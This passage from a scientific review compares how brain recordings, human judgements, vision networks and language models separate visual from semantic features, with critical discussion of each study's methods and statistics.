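Groen and colleagues scanned eight people who silently named each scene, to test whether function was missing from the other two areas because participants had ignored the scenes while they watched the cross. In the parahippocampal and occipital place areas, naming raised the correlation with the network's table, the visual candidate, but did not reliably change the correlations with the function and object tables. This result counts against inattention as the explanation.

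A search of the whole brain did find activity that followed the function table, in regions beside and below the scene areas. The scene categories that stood out most there were mainly those whose photographs showed people doing something, so the activity may reflect bodies or movement. The activity also did not correlate with the participants' arrangements. Groen and colleagues suggest that function may matter only when people compare scenes side by side, which participants did not do in the scanner.

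The network learnt from category labels, so its late layers may contain some semantic information. But in the parahippocampal place area, the third of eight layers matched the brain about as well as the last two. In the occipital place area, a network trained on scenes matched best at the third layer and less well after that. Features of moderate complexity, such as textures and simple combinations of edges, may therefore be enough to explain the match. Activity in these areas correlated with people's arrangements of the scenes, so it is related to how people judge scenes. But the network could also explain most of the variance that the arrangements explained there.

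### Labels from people who looked at the pictures

In *Deep neural networks and visuo-semantic models explain complementary components*, Jozwik, Kietzmann and colleagues (2023) reached a different result for higher visual areas, where people's labels for pictures explained more than vision networks did. They used 92 pictures of faces, bodies, and natural and manufactured objects on a grey background. Fifteen people listed the visible features and categories of each picture, and another 14 ticked the labels that applied. The researchers then merged labels that had been ticked for nearly the same pictures, which left 119 features, such as "green", "furry" and "ear", and 110 categories, such as "great dane", "dog" and "organism".

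Although these labels are words, all the information in them comes from people who looked at the pictures, not from language. A text embedding places "dog" near "wolf" because the two words occur in similar sentences. In the tables of Jozwik and colleagues, a label records only whether people thought it applied to a picture, and two pictures differ on a label if it applies to just one of them. Replacing "ear" with a number throughout would leave every distance between pictures unchanged. The labels already contain the results of human vision, whereas a vision network has to start from pixels.

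The brain data came from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head many times a second. The researchers used these fields to estimate the activity of three stages of visual cortex in 15 people. They fitted the labels and the layers of two vision networks to the brain's table at each moment. They then tested the predictions on pictures left out of the fitting and calculated unique variance by subtraction.

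In the earliest visual areas, the networks explained more variance than the labels from 66 to 128 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and again after about 420 milliseconds. In the intermediate areas, the two did not differ reliably. In the higher areas, the labels explained unique variance starting at 104 milliseconds, and they explained more than the networks from 146 to 488 milliseconds, with interruptions. When tested alone, the networks explained some variance there between 182 and 270 milliseconds, but none of it was unique to them.

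The labels' advantage is partly perceptual. Jozwik and colleagues divided the labels into seven groups and tested the best groups together with the networks. Only two groups explained unique variance in the higher areas. One was object parts, such as "eye" and "ear", which are perceptual features, and the other was basic categories, such as "dog", which are semantic. The group with the broadest categories explained no detectable variance even on its own, which counts against explaining the result by a coarse animate–inanimate distinction that can be mistaken for a semantic map. The object-part labels may still have captured some of that distinction, though, since eyes and ears also separate animals from most objects.

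The comparison also let the labels be fitted more flexibly than the networks. Each of the 229 labels had its own weight, while each of the 26 network layers had a single weight for all its units. Testing on new pictures guards against a spurious fit from the extra weights, but it doesn't let the networks' individual features be reweighted to match the brain. Jozwik and colleagues note that in earlier fMRI studies, networks accounted for higher visual areas after researchers had recombined the networks' features to stress divisions such as faces versus everything else. The networks may therefore contain much of the missing information in the wrong proportions. Object parts and basic categories were also the two largest groups of labels, with 82 and 67, compared with 10 for colour and 15 for shape.

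The same difference in weights may help explain why people's object labels did so poorly in the scene study. That study combined all the object labels into one table with one weight, and the network's layer likewise had one table and one weight. The pictures also differed, since scenes contain many objects and each of the 92 pictures showed only one.

### When descriptions add to a vision network

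Rong, Gifford and colleagues (2025), in *The time course of visuo-semantic representations in the human brain*, used a language-derived candidate. The vision-language model GPT-4V wrote five descriptions of about 26 words each for more than 16,000 photographs of objects, and a text model turned the descriptions into embeddings. The visual candidate was CORnet-S, a network trained to name objects. The two candidates' measures of similarity between photographs correlated at 0.24.

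Ten people had viewed the photographs while scalp electrodes recorded their EEG. Rong and colleagues used ridge regression to predict the EEG signal at each electrode and moment, using the network, the descriptions or both as predictors. They tested the predictions on 200 new photographs. The table gives times in milliseconds after a photograph appeared.

| Measure | Network: start | Network: peak | Descriptions: start | Descriptions: peak |
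|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction on its own | 40 | 110 | 50 | 365 |
| Partial correlation | 35 | 90 | 145 | 365 |
| Unique variance | 40 | 90 | 300 | 365 |

On their own, the descriptions predicted the signal from 50 milliseconds, only about 10 milliseconds after the network. An effect this early is unlikely to come from meaning. A description that mentions sky, snow or a yellow object contains information about brightness and colour, which the network can also supply. The descriptions began to predict part of the signal that the network did not about 100 to 250 milliseconds later, depending on the measure. Reporting only how well each candidate predicts by itself would have dated the language-derived contribution far too early.

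The contribution starts at 145 milliseconds by one way of isolating it and at 300 milliseconds by the other. A partial correlation of 0.1 amounts to 1% of the remaining variance, so a weak early effect may be easier to detect as a correlation than as a share of variance. Both measures peak at 365 milliseconds, and partial correlation also has a smaller peak at 200 milliseconds, over the sides of the back of the head. Rong and colleagues compare the later peak with the N400, a brain response that occurs about 400 milliseconds after a stimulus and that psychologists associate with access to meaning. The similar timing and location suggest a connection, but they do not show what the descriptions contributed.

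The researchers tested this by changing the text. Descriptions assigned to the wrong photographs explained nothing in the recordings beyond what the network already explained. Object names alone helped, but less than full descriptions did. Nouns and adjectives taken from the descriptions each helped, while verbs did not. The nouns covered much more than the main object. For a photograph of a golden retriever on a beach, they named the waves, the sky, a paw and joy. Training a network to name a single object does little to make it encode the background, so the part of the recordings that only language explained probably reflects, in part, visible things that the network left out. But the descriptions also improved on MoCo, a network trained without labels, from about 150 milliseconds, so training on object names cannot fully explain the result.

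At 146 milliseconds, the human labels began to match the brain recordings better than the networks did. Partial correlation first showed a contribution from the descriptions at almost exactly the same time. Because the labels responsible included object parts, this agreement does not show when the brain starts to represent meaning. It may show when the brain distinguishes things that people would name but that these vision networks represent poorly.

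### Electrodes inside the brain

Scalp recordings cannot show precisely which regions produce a signal. In *Characterization of the spatiotemporal representations of visual, semantic, and memorability features*, Wang, Brunner and colleagues (2026) recorded from electrodes implanted in 20 patients for medical reasons. The patients looked at 500 photographs from 50 categories and pressed a button when one appeared twice in a row. Of 5,143 recording sites, 1,678 responded to the photographs.

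The visual table came from an image classifier and the semantic table from SGPT, the language model that had served as the semantic candidate for celebrity faces. A third table came from a network that predicts memorability, the tendency of some pictures to stick in most people's memories. The three tables correlated with one another. At each site, Wang and colleagues correlated the activity table with each of them:

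- In the ventral temporal cortex, which includes the higher visual areas, 63 of 462 sites followed the visual table, 51 the semantic table and 32 the memorability table.
- In the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, 31 of 285 sites followed the semantic table.
- In the prefrontal cortex, 12 of 112 sites followed the memorability table.

These numbers are all higher than chance would produce, but 5% of sites would pass the test by chance. So about 14 of the 31 semantic sites in the medial temporal lobe and about six of the 12 in the prefrontal cortex could be false positives.

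Wang and colleagues conclude that distinct populations of neurons in the ventral temporal cortex represent the three kinds of feature, because few sites followed more than one table. Their test supports a weaker claim, that whether a site follows the visual table does not seem to predict whether it also follows the semantic one. If the visual and semantic sites were scattered independently, about seven of the 462 sites would follow both tables by chance. Separate populations would overlap less than that, but the actual overlap did not differ reliably from chance.

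Partial correlations provide better evidence for separate contributions. In the ventral temporal cortex, the match with each table survived when the researchers controlled for the other two. They also recorded single neurons in the amygdala and hippocampus, where the average correlation with the language-derived semantic table was 0.14, and 0.13 after controlling for visual features and memorability. Hardly any of these neurons' match with the semantic table therefore depends on what it shares with the visual one. An fMRI dataset from eight other people gave similar results. More of the fusiform gyrus, a part of the ventral temporal cortex, tracked visual features than semantic ones, and the reverse was true of the medial temporal lobe.

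The semantic table began to match activity in the medial temporal lobe at 90 milliseconds, only 20 milliseconds after the visual table began to match activity in the ventral temporal cortex. Wang and colleagues call this surprising, but they measured these timings with ordinary correlations, which the EEG results show can be misleading about timing, and at sites selected because they followed the table in question. The order of the peaks is more informative, and it was the same with a second set of photographs. The visual match peaked at 350 milliseconds with the first set and 290 with the second, while the semantic and memorability matches both peaked at 410 with the first set and 450 with the second.

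Memorability, like pleasantness in the study of filmed actions, is a third kind of feature that a visual and a semantic table would not have captured separately. Wang and colleagues did not partition the variance in the prefrontal cortex, so it is unclear how much of the memorability match there is unique.

### Why captions predict visual cortex

Embeddings of image captions predict activity in viewers' higher visual areas, even though the viewers never see the captions and the text models were trained without images. In *Visual representations in the human brain are aligned with large language models* (preprint 2022, journal version 2025), Doerig and colleagues proposed that such embeddings capture the kind of information the brain extracts from a scene, including how its objects relate to one another. They found that embeddings of whole captions matched brain activity better than the separate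 words did. They also trained image networks to produce the caption embeddings, and these networks matched brain activity better than many established vision models.

To test whether this result means that language has shaped human visual cortex, Conwell and colleagues (2025) studied animals without language. Their preprint *Monkey See, Model Knew* reports that large language models accurately predict visual responses in non-human primates as well as in humans. Language could not have organised a monkey's visual cortex, so the match must come from something else that text and the monkey's brain have in common. The obvious candidate is the world that both reflect. Boats occur with water and faces with bodies, whether an animal sees them or a person writes about them. Similarly, *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) uses human language to characterise neurons in monkey visual cortex, which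 requires only that people have words for what the neurons respond to.

The monkey result is evidence that the match does not require language, but it is not evidence against higher visual areas tracking semantic features. Without words, monkeys can distinguish food from things they cannot eat and familiar animals from strangers, which are differences in what things are or what one can do with them. The result also does not show that the features are perceptual, because a caption that mentions a banana could predict the activity of a monkey's neurons either because bananas are yellow and curved or because they are food.

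The dispute is partly about what "aligned with language models" means. Doerig and Conwell can both be right if it means only that distances between caption embeddings resemble distances between brain responses. The monkey result is a serious objection to the stronger claim that human vision has acquired a format from language. Language could still have an effect beyond what the two species share. To test this, researchers would have to measure how much captions add to a good vision model in each species, using the same photographs. If captions added the same amount in both, that would suggest language contributes nothing specific to humans. A larger gain in humans would be harder to interpret, because people also know more than monkeys about trains and kitchens, and because fMRI and single-neuron recordings differ in noise and resolution.

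Captions have another advantage, unrelated to language in the viewer's brain, because a person or a vision-language model wrote each one from the photograph. As with the human labels, a visual system had already identified the objects and selected the important ones. A text model trained without images therefore receives the results of visual processing in compressed form. This may make the agreement less surprising. It is also consistent with the finding that people's arrangements of photographs and of captions predicted activity in much the same visual areas, and that neither reliably predicted activity the other did not.

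### Different captions, different scores

If the success of captions depends partly on who wrote them, different captions should give different results. Bavaresco and colleagues tested this with the brain activity of eight people who had viewed 906 photographs. They compared six sets of captions, one written by online workers for the COCO photo collection and five by vision-language models. They turned each set into embeddings with five other models, trained only on text. They then used the embeddings to predict activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places, both directly with ridge regression and by RSA.

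The table gives their estimates for captions embedded with Qwen3 Embedding, one of the two best text models. All values are correlations. Molmo is the vision-language model that wrote the longest captions.

| Areas | Direct: COCO | Direct: best machine captions | RSA: COCO | RSA: Molmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodies | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Faces | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Places | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.14 | lower than COCO |

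In the place areas, the best machine captions raise the share of variance explained from about 10% to 13%. In a variance partition, the additional 3 percentage points would count toward language, as either unique or shared variance, although the photographs, the brains and the text model are the same. Earlier studies of these data averaged the embeddings of five COCO captions for each photograph. When Bavaresco and colleagues did the same, the COCO captions predicted the brain about as well as a single machine caption. One worker's caption is evidently a noisy measure of what a photograph shows, and noise in a candidate lowers its score whether or not the brain tracks meaning.

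The machine captions that best predicted brain activity were also longer. Molmo's captions averaged 37 words, compared with 11 for COCO, and 16% of their words were adjectives, compared with 7%. Bavaresco and colleagues measured how visual each caption was by adding up people's ratings of how strongly they experience each word's meaning by sight. The totals were 93 for Molmo and 28 for COCO, but both come to about 2.5 per word, so Molmo's total is higher because its captions are longer, not because its words are more visual on average. Phi-4's captions were as short as COCO's but more fluent, and they predicted activity slightly better, so length is not the only factor.

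The researchers describe caption embeddings as lacking "any strictly-visual property". That is true of the text models' training, but the longer captions describe colours and layout, and a visual area whose activity the embeddings predict may be responding to those features. Captions that leave out appearance would test this more directly than another long description.

The choice of text model affected the results more consistently than the choice of captions. Qwen3 Embedding and KaLM Embedding, which were trained to compare the meanings of texts, outperformed BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1. In the place areas, how the caption sets ranked also depended on the text model. The COCO captions matched the brain's table better than four of the five machine sets with Qwen3 Embedding, but were among the worst with the other text models. A researcher who tried only one text model could therefore draw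 the wrong conclusion about the captions.

The best layer also differed between brain areas. In Qwen3 Embedding, the RSA match with the face and body areas peaked at layer 24, while the match with the place areas was low until the late layers and peaked at layer 31. In KaLM Embedding, the match with the place areas again peaked later, at layer 46. Using one layer for all areas would make some of them look less semantic than others only because of the layer chosen. Bavaresco and colleagues avoided this by reporting the best layer for each person or voxel. However, the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck, and a model with more layers has more chances of getting a high score this way.

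The best captions did only slightly worse than image features from vision networks at predicting brain responses directly, and about equally well by RSA. The researchers scored the two kinds of features separately, so the similar scores do not show how much of the explained variance they share. For example, if the predictions from each kind correlate at 0.36 with a voxel's responses, each kind uniquely explains less than 1% of the variance in those responses when the two sets of predictions correlate at 0.90 with each other, but 7% when they correlate at 0.30.

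## Activations of vision networks

The studies of human judgements and brain recordings mostly used vision networks such as VGG-16 as candidate models of perceptual features, which assumes that the networks' activations reflect appearance. But VGG-16 learnt to sort photographs into categories, so its late layers may also group objects by what they are. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) tested the network itself. They condensed its activations into 70 dimensions and asked raters whether each one was visual, semantic or a mixture. Visual dimensions outweighed semantic ones in the network, while the reverse was true of dimensions derived from people's choices.

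### From activations to odd-one-out choices

The human data came from an existing set of 4.7 million choices. Participants saw photographs of three objects at a time, drawn from a set of 1,854, and picked the one least like the other two. To get comparable data from VGG-16, the researchers ran 24,102 photographs of the same objects through the network and recorded the activations of its penultimate layer, which has 4,096 units. For each of 20 million random triplets of photographs, they computed the dot product of each pair of activation patterns by multiplying the patterns unit by unit and adding up the products. They treated the pair with the largest dot product as the most similar and the third photograph as the odd one out.

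When the odd one out among three objects is chosen by dot product, the strength of a response can affect the choice. Suppose two units respond to a lemon with (3, 1), to a tennis ball with (2, 1) and to a banana with (1, 3). The dot products are 7 for lemon and ball, 6 for lemon and banana, and 5 for ball and banana, so lemon and ball are the most similar pair and the banana is the odd one out. If the banana's response were twice as strong, (2, 6), the last two products would double to 12 and 10, and the ball would become the odd one out. Cosine similarity ignores response strength and would pick the banana in both cases.

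The researchers then fitted one embedding to the human choices and another to the network's. An embedding gives every photograph a weight on each dimension. If y_i, y_j and y_k are the weights of three photographs, the probability that i and j form the most similar pair is:

exp(y_i · y_j) / (exp(y_i · y_j) + exp(y_i · y_k) + exp(y_j · y_k))

The fit starts from 150 dimensions with random weights and adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices probable, while pushing most of them towards 0. It drops dimensions that matter to very few objects. Weights cannot be negative, so dimensions cannot cancel one another out, and one can interpret a dimension by looking at the photographs with high weights on it. The researchers ran the fit 32 times from different random starts and kept the most reproducible result, which had 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people. The network's dimensions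 captured 84% of the variance in its original similarities. The human dimensions captured 83% of the variance in human similarities, or 91% of what the noise in the data allowed.

### How raters classified the dimensions

Two experts from the laboratory looked at the highest-scoring photographs for each dimension and classified the dimension as mainly visual, mainly semantic, mixed or unclear. They did not know whether a dimension came from people or a network. They agreed 82% of the time, and a third rater settled the disagreements. Another 12 people described the network's dimensions in their own words. The semantic dimensions included food and technology, and the visual ones included "round", "green" and "stringy". One mixed dimension combined "green" with "organic".

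The raters found six of the network's 70 dimensions (8.6%) and five of the 68 human ones (7.4%) unclear. Of the rest, the human dimensions were mostly semantic, with few mixed, while the network had larger proportions of visual and mixed dimensions. The researchers also removed one dimension at a time from the embeddings to measure how much the predicted choice changed. For example, if a lemon, a banana and a tennis ball all have weights of 1 on "yellow", and the two fruits also have weights of 1 on "fruit", the ball is the odd one out with a probability of 0.58. Removing "fruit" lowers the probability to 0.33, but removing "yellow" doesn't change it, because all three objects have the same weight on it. In 10 million triplets, the dimension that mattered most was usually semantic for people and more often visual or mixed for VGG-16. People and the network often agreed on the odd one out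 even though different dimensions had led to the choice.

In the study's preprint, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) report the same ratings for four more networks: the image classifiers ResNet50 and DenseNet, Barlow Twins, which learnt without labels, and CLIP. All four leaned towards visual dimensions more than people did. The lean was smallest in CLIP, which was trained on captions. Within VGG-16, the lean was strongest in the early layers and weakest in the penultimate one.

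The contrast with people depends on the participants' task. They compared objects, and comparison can bring in knowledge that plays little part in recognising an object. Groen and colleagues found such a gap for scenes, where people's arrangements reflected what one can do in a place but activity in two scene areas of the brain hardly did. Mahner and colleagues accept that human object recognition may itself be largely visual. They asked some participants to attend to the object and others to the whole image, which made no detectable difference. But neither instruction mentioned appearance or meaning, and the celebrity experiments show that mentioning them can matter a great deal.

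VGG-16 may still encode semantic information despite the lean in its choices. The dot product weights every unit equally, so easily learnt features can dominate the choices, as they dominated the activations in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments. VGG-16's last layer, which classifies the image, applies its own weights to the same activations and may rely on dimensions that contribute little to the similarities.

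### Whether the labels hold up

The researchers first fitted a regression that predicts each dimension from the activations, so that they could score new images. It explained more than 75% of the variance for every dimension. To test the labels, they then mapped which regions of a photograph contributed to its score on a dimension, generated artificial images that scored as high as possible on it, and altered single properties of existing photographs, for example by turning a white toilet black or making bottles more curved. The results largely agreed with the labels.

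The network's dimensions did less well when compared with human ones. The best-matched pairs correlated at up to 0.80, but even similar-looking pairs differed in what they covered. The human dimension for animals consistently gave animals high weights. Its counterpart in VGG-16 gave some animals very low weights, and gave high weights to cages, mesh and natural objects. The network's "string" dimension included things that were not string-like, perhaps because they were thin and curvy. The three tests could easily miss such differences because they mostly examine what raises a score, whereas the label "animal" also implies that all animals should score high and that a cage should not. Martin Hebart, the study's last author, recalls in the Max Planck Society's *Does AI perceive and make sense of the world the same way* that the network's dimensions had at first seemed very similar to human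 ones.

To check that the classification did not merely reflect the raters' habits, the researchers predicted each dimension from a text-only model's embeddings of the objects' names. These embeddings should predict semantic dimensions better than visual ones. A cut-off at an R² of 20–30% separated the two kinds best, with an accuracy of 90% for the human dimensions (the average of the shares of semantic and visual dimensions identified correctly). This supports the ratings, but 90% is the best result over a range of cut-offs, and the researchers left out the mixed and unclear dimensions, which are the hardest to classify. Like other language-derived candidates, the name embeddings also carry some information about appearance, so they may partly predict visual dimensions.

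### Labelling compared with variance partitioning

Labelling needs no candidate tables, so it can reveal features that nobody thought to measure. A researcher building a perceptual table would probably include colour and shape but not stringiness. In a partition, the variance due to stringiness would then remain unexplained, or be attributed to language if the captions mentioned ropes and noodles.

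However, the result depends on the raters, especially where appearance and meaning go together. If all the photographs that score high on a dimension show furry animals, a rater could reasonably call it visual, semantic or mixed. Variance partitioning would count this overlap as shared variance, whereas with labelling the rater decides how to classify it. The experts initially disagreed on 18% of dimensions, or about 13 out of 70, so a difference of a few dimensions between two networks means little. The contrast between people and all five networks is better supported, because the raters did not know where each dimension came from and the text embeddings gave a similar pattern.

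### Images that separate shape from category

Using images in which an object's shape does not reveal its category can remove some of this ambiguity. *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues, 2020) used two such sets of greyscale photographs. Set A has 32 images, half of them animals, with equal numbers of elongated and compact objects in each half. Set B has 54 images, one for each combination of nine shapes and six categories, such as tools, minerals and fruit or vegetables. A simple description of each image's coarse layout predicted shape well but category worse than chance.

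People arranged the images once by perceived shape and once by meaning, producing the two candidate tables. The tables correlated at 0.006 for set B but at 0.48 for set A, despite the balanced design, so the researchers used partial correlations. The researchers compared both tables with every layer of four image classifiers with eight to 50 layers. In most cases, the first layer already matched the shape table reliably, while the match with the meaning table stayed near or below the significance threshold until the last few layers and peaked in the final one. The table shows the correlations for that final layer, which comes just before the network's classification output.

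| Network | Set A: shape | Set A: category | Set B: shape | Set B: category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| VGG-19 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| ResNet50 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

ResNet50's 0.22 is doubtful, because the article's text gives a range of 0.34 to 0.42 for that column. Shape and category are practically uncorrelated in set B, so squaring each one's correlation with a network gives the share of variance in ranks that it uniquely explains. In VGG-19, shape explains about 8% and category 13%. In CaffeNet, shape explains 13% and category 6%. Together, they explain only 19–23% in any of the four networks. Some of the remainder is due to noise in the arrangements, which came from 16 people, but much of it probably reflects features in neither table.

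Texture is one such feature. The results for set B support Zeman and colleagues' conclusion that the networks represent category independently of shape. However, a network could still group the images by category using texture alone, because animals may have fur or scales whatever their outline, and tools are often smooth. Using greyscale images rules out colour as an explanation, but not texture. The networks had also learnt to name categories, so category matters most in the layer closest to the output, as expected. The same order appeared when the researchers compared the networks with fMRI recordings. Early visual cortex matched earlier layers best, and the front part of the ventral temporal cortex matched the final layer best.

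The set B results for three of the networks first appeared in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, and Zeman and colleagues added ResNet50 and set A. The closest equivalent with recent models is *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), which uses pictures made of the same puzzle pieces, arranged to show different objects. In early layers, activations were more similar for two pictures made of the same pieces than for two pictures of the same category made of different pieces. In late layers, the order reversed. This shift was strongest in the models that were best at recognising objects from the arrangement of their parts. It also occurred in DINOv2, which was trained without category labels.

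The puzzle pictures hold local texture constant, but two pictures of a bear made from different pieces probably still share a bear's overall shape, which could explain the results. Zeman's set B controls for overall shape but not for local texture, so texture remains a possible explanation there. A stricter test would cross category with both shape and texture, although few real objects would fit every combination.

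Networks follow appearance less than the brain does for some objects that look like animals, such as a mug shaped like a cow. Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023), in *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, used EEG to show that the brain's first response to such objects closely resembles its response to real animals. Signs that they are objects appear later and are weaker. Ordinary image classifiers do not have this bias towards animals. The contrast between visual networks and semantic people therefore does not hold for every set of images or every measure of human processing. The finding does not prove that the classifiers represent meaning, since a handle or a glazed surface may be enough to place the mug among other mugs.

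### Dimensions that different networks share

The dimensions in VGG-16 could be a product of its architecture or its training task. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) examined which dimensions recur across networks. They divided each layer's activations into principal components, which are uncorrelated dimensions ordered by how much variance they explain. They then used the activations of each of the other networks they studied to predict each component on new images. A component's universality is the median correlation between its predicted and actual values.

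One set contained 20 copies of a network that differed only in their random starting weights. Another contained 19 architectures trained on the same task, and a third contained nine copies of ResNet-50 trained on different tasks, including naming objects, solving jigsaw puzzles and detecting how an image had been rotated. Across all three sets, most of the more than 200,000 dimensions were specific to one network. A small group was highly universal, and activity in the visual cortex of eight people also predicted this group well. These dimensions appeared at every depth, from low-level image statistics in early layers to groupings of people, food, animals and sports in late ones.

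To check the late groupings, Chen and Bonner took the 100 most universal dimensions from the penultimate layers of the nine networks. Across 73,000 photographs, the dissimilarity matrix for these dimensions correlated at 0.37 with one based on caption embeddings, compared with 0.00 for the 100 least universal dimensions. Most of the match came from training, since the 100 most universal dimensions of untrained networks correlated with the captions at only 0.05. Untrained networks also shared many dimensions, but these mainly reflected broad gradients of brightness.

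It is less certain what the match consists of. A correlation of 0.37 corresponds to about 14% of the variance, and the comparison included no perceptual alternative to the captions, so it cannot show how much of that variance only the captions explain. The results from untrained networks rule out simple brightness patterns as the explanation, but not the more complex visual features that networks learn. Mahner's finding that visual dimensions dominate is therefore compatible with Chen and Bonner's result. The 100 dimensions also came from nine networks and were chosen because the networks share them, so the same few groupings may appear many times.

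Shared dimensions also make it harder to use networks to explain the brain. When Chen and Bonner reduced each trained network to its five or ten most universal dimensions, its RSA score with visual cortex hardly fell, and the average score across networks rose slightly. A high score is therefore little evidence of which task a network learnt, because networks trained on quite different tasks share the dimensions that produce it.

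### Semantic structure without training on language

Like the monkeys' visual cortex, a vision network can match text embeddings without any training on captions. The evidence comes from the universal dimensions. To score high on universality, a dimension had to be predictable from at least half of the other networks in its set. In the set with different tasks, object naming used category labels, but the other tasks mostly derived their training signal from the images themselves. The high-scoring dimensions still resembled the structure of captions. If a vision-language model groups objects by meaning, a further comparison is therefore needed before attributing this to the captions it learnt from.

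CLIP's smaller visual bias could be an effect of language, but Mahner and colleagues also mention its larger and more diverse training data. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) gives some support to the second explanation. Models trained on images with text, and a large image classifier trained on a very large labelled collection without captions, came closest to people's odd-one-out choices for almost every type of concept. On triplets where people strongly agree, both kinds of model made almost no errors, while classifiers trained on the smaller ImageNet collection made many. This shows that a model can reach this level without training on sentences, although words could still have an effect, since category labels are words too.

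*A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* tested whether CLIP's image encoder grouped objects that look like animals, such as a cow-shaped mug, with animals or with other objects. The encoder's table correlated at 0.36 with the animal grouping and 0.37 with the object grouping, so these items fell between the two. An ordinary classifier grouped them more clearly with objects. If captions had simply made the representation more semantic, CLIP should have grouped them with objects at least as clearly as the classifier did. However, CLIP's training captions may have mentioned both the mug and the cow.

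Language may contribute more to attributes than to broad categories. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026) describes DINOv2 as strong on category distinctions but weak on the attributes that captions name. Of 15 properties, only animacy, real-world size and whether one can move through a scene passed the study's screening test for DINOv2. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences' *When AI "thinks" like us*, vision models also generally miss hierarchies of categories and struggle with things that are related in meaning but look different. The institute's researchers and their partners developed AligNet, a method that adds human semantic structure to such models.

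These gaps suggest where to look for an effect of language. A model that groups apples with pears may have learnt this from their shape and the bowls they lie in. A candle and a torch look different but both give light, so appearance would be a weaker explanation for grouping them. But an image-only network may still have learnt the connection from the dark rooms where both appear.

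## Activations of language models trained without and with images

A network trained only on images can group objects much as captions do, and a language model trained only on text can group colour words much as people group the colours they see. In the activations of BERT, one such language model, the nearest neighbours of "violet" include "purple", "lavender" and "pink", and the most distant colour words include "olive" and "black".

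### Colour words in text-only models

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared the perceived differences between colours with the differences between colour words' activations in three text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They used the 18 words that English speakers had chosen most often when naming 330 colour samples. For the perceived differences, they averaged the samples that people had given each name and measured the distances between the averages in CIELAB, a colour space in which distances follow perceived differences. For the models, they put each colour word into the same 366 sentences, of the form "the skirt is red", and averaged its activations.

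The Kendall correlation between the tables for BERT and for the colours was 0.24 at BERT's best layer and averaged 0.19 across layers. Abdou and colleagues conclude that large models encode colour markedly better than simple word statistics do. This is true when the comparison is with counts of neighbouring words, which scored 0.11 to 0.17. But fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed embedding, scored 0.23, about the same as BERT's best layer.

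A second test produced much higher scores. The researchers predicted the CIELAB position of each colour sample from a weighted sum of activations and checked the predictions on samples left out of the fitting. For BERT, the explained variance was about 75 percentage points higher than with shuffled colours. However, this test is easier to pass than it seems, because the researchers represented each sample by averaging the embeddings of the words people had used for it, so the fitted and tested samples were made from the same 18 words. As long as those embeddings differ enough from one another, a weighted sum can assign a typical colour to each word and will then place a new sample called "green" among the greens. When BERT received the colour words without a sentence, its RSA correlation averaged only 0.01 across layers, but its score on the second test was still 0.73.

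Abdou and colleagues also found that colour words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", matched colour space less well, while those that modify many different nouns matched it better. How often a word occurs in direct statements such as "the banana is yellow" made no detectable difference. The match therefore depends partly on how people use colour words, as one would expect if the models learnt it from usage.

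### Similarity ratings for six senses

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) studied language models' answers instead of their activations. They gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 text descriptions of pairs of stimuli and asked them to rate how similar each pair was. They described colours by hexadecimal code, such as #FF0000 for red. The table shows the correlations they highlight between a model's average ratings and human data.

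| Stimuli | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
| Loudness | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| Colour | GPT-4 | 0.89 |
| Consonants | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Taste | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
| Timbre of instruments | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

Noise in the human data explains some of the differences between the senses. Two halves of the human ratings correlated at 0.90 for pitch but only 0.46 for consonants, so 0.57 is a good result for consonants.

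The models could estimate some similarities by arithmetic, because the prompts described colors by hexadecimal codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue as numbers, and tones by their frequencies. Each prompt also contained three human ratings as examples. But the models did more than compare magnitudes, since they rated tones exactly an octave apart as more similar than tones slightly closer together, as Western listeners do. They could have learned this pattern from books on music theory.

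The similarities between words implied by a model's answers may differ from those in its activations. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in eight language models, using 5,000 nouns. In one task, the models saw a cue word and chose the two most closely related words from 16 candidates. In the other, they gave five associations of their own. Similarities derived from the choices matched those in the activations substantially better than similarities derived from free association did. They also helped predict activation similarities for new words, adding information that fastText, BERT and the average of the other models didn't provide. Answers therefore carry some information about activations, but how much depends on the task. Both tasks concerned meaning rather than the senses, so they cannot show how closely GPT-4's activations followed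 its ratings of pitch or colour.

### Colour, pitch, taste and emotion, layer by layer

Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, measured activations directly. They used four small open models (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-7B and Qwen-3-4B) and gave each a short prompt for every stimulus:

- Colour: "The description of the color given as", followed by a hexadecimal code.
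- Pitch: "The description of sound of musical tone", followed by a frequency and "Hz".
- Taste: "The description of taste on tongue given by", followed by the name of a taste.
- Emotion: "Describe the person who is feeling", followed by an emotion.

The researchers recorded the activations of the last prompt token at every layer and computed the cosine distances between stimuli. For colour, pitch and taste, they compared these distances with the human data that Marjieh and colleagues compiled. For emotion, they used ratings of how pleasant, arousing and controllable people considered the feeling that each word describes.

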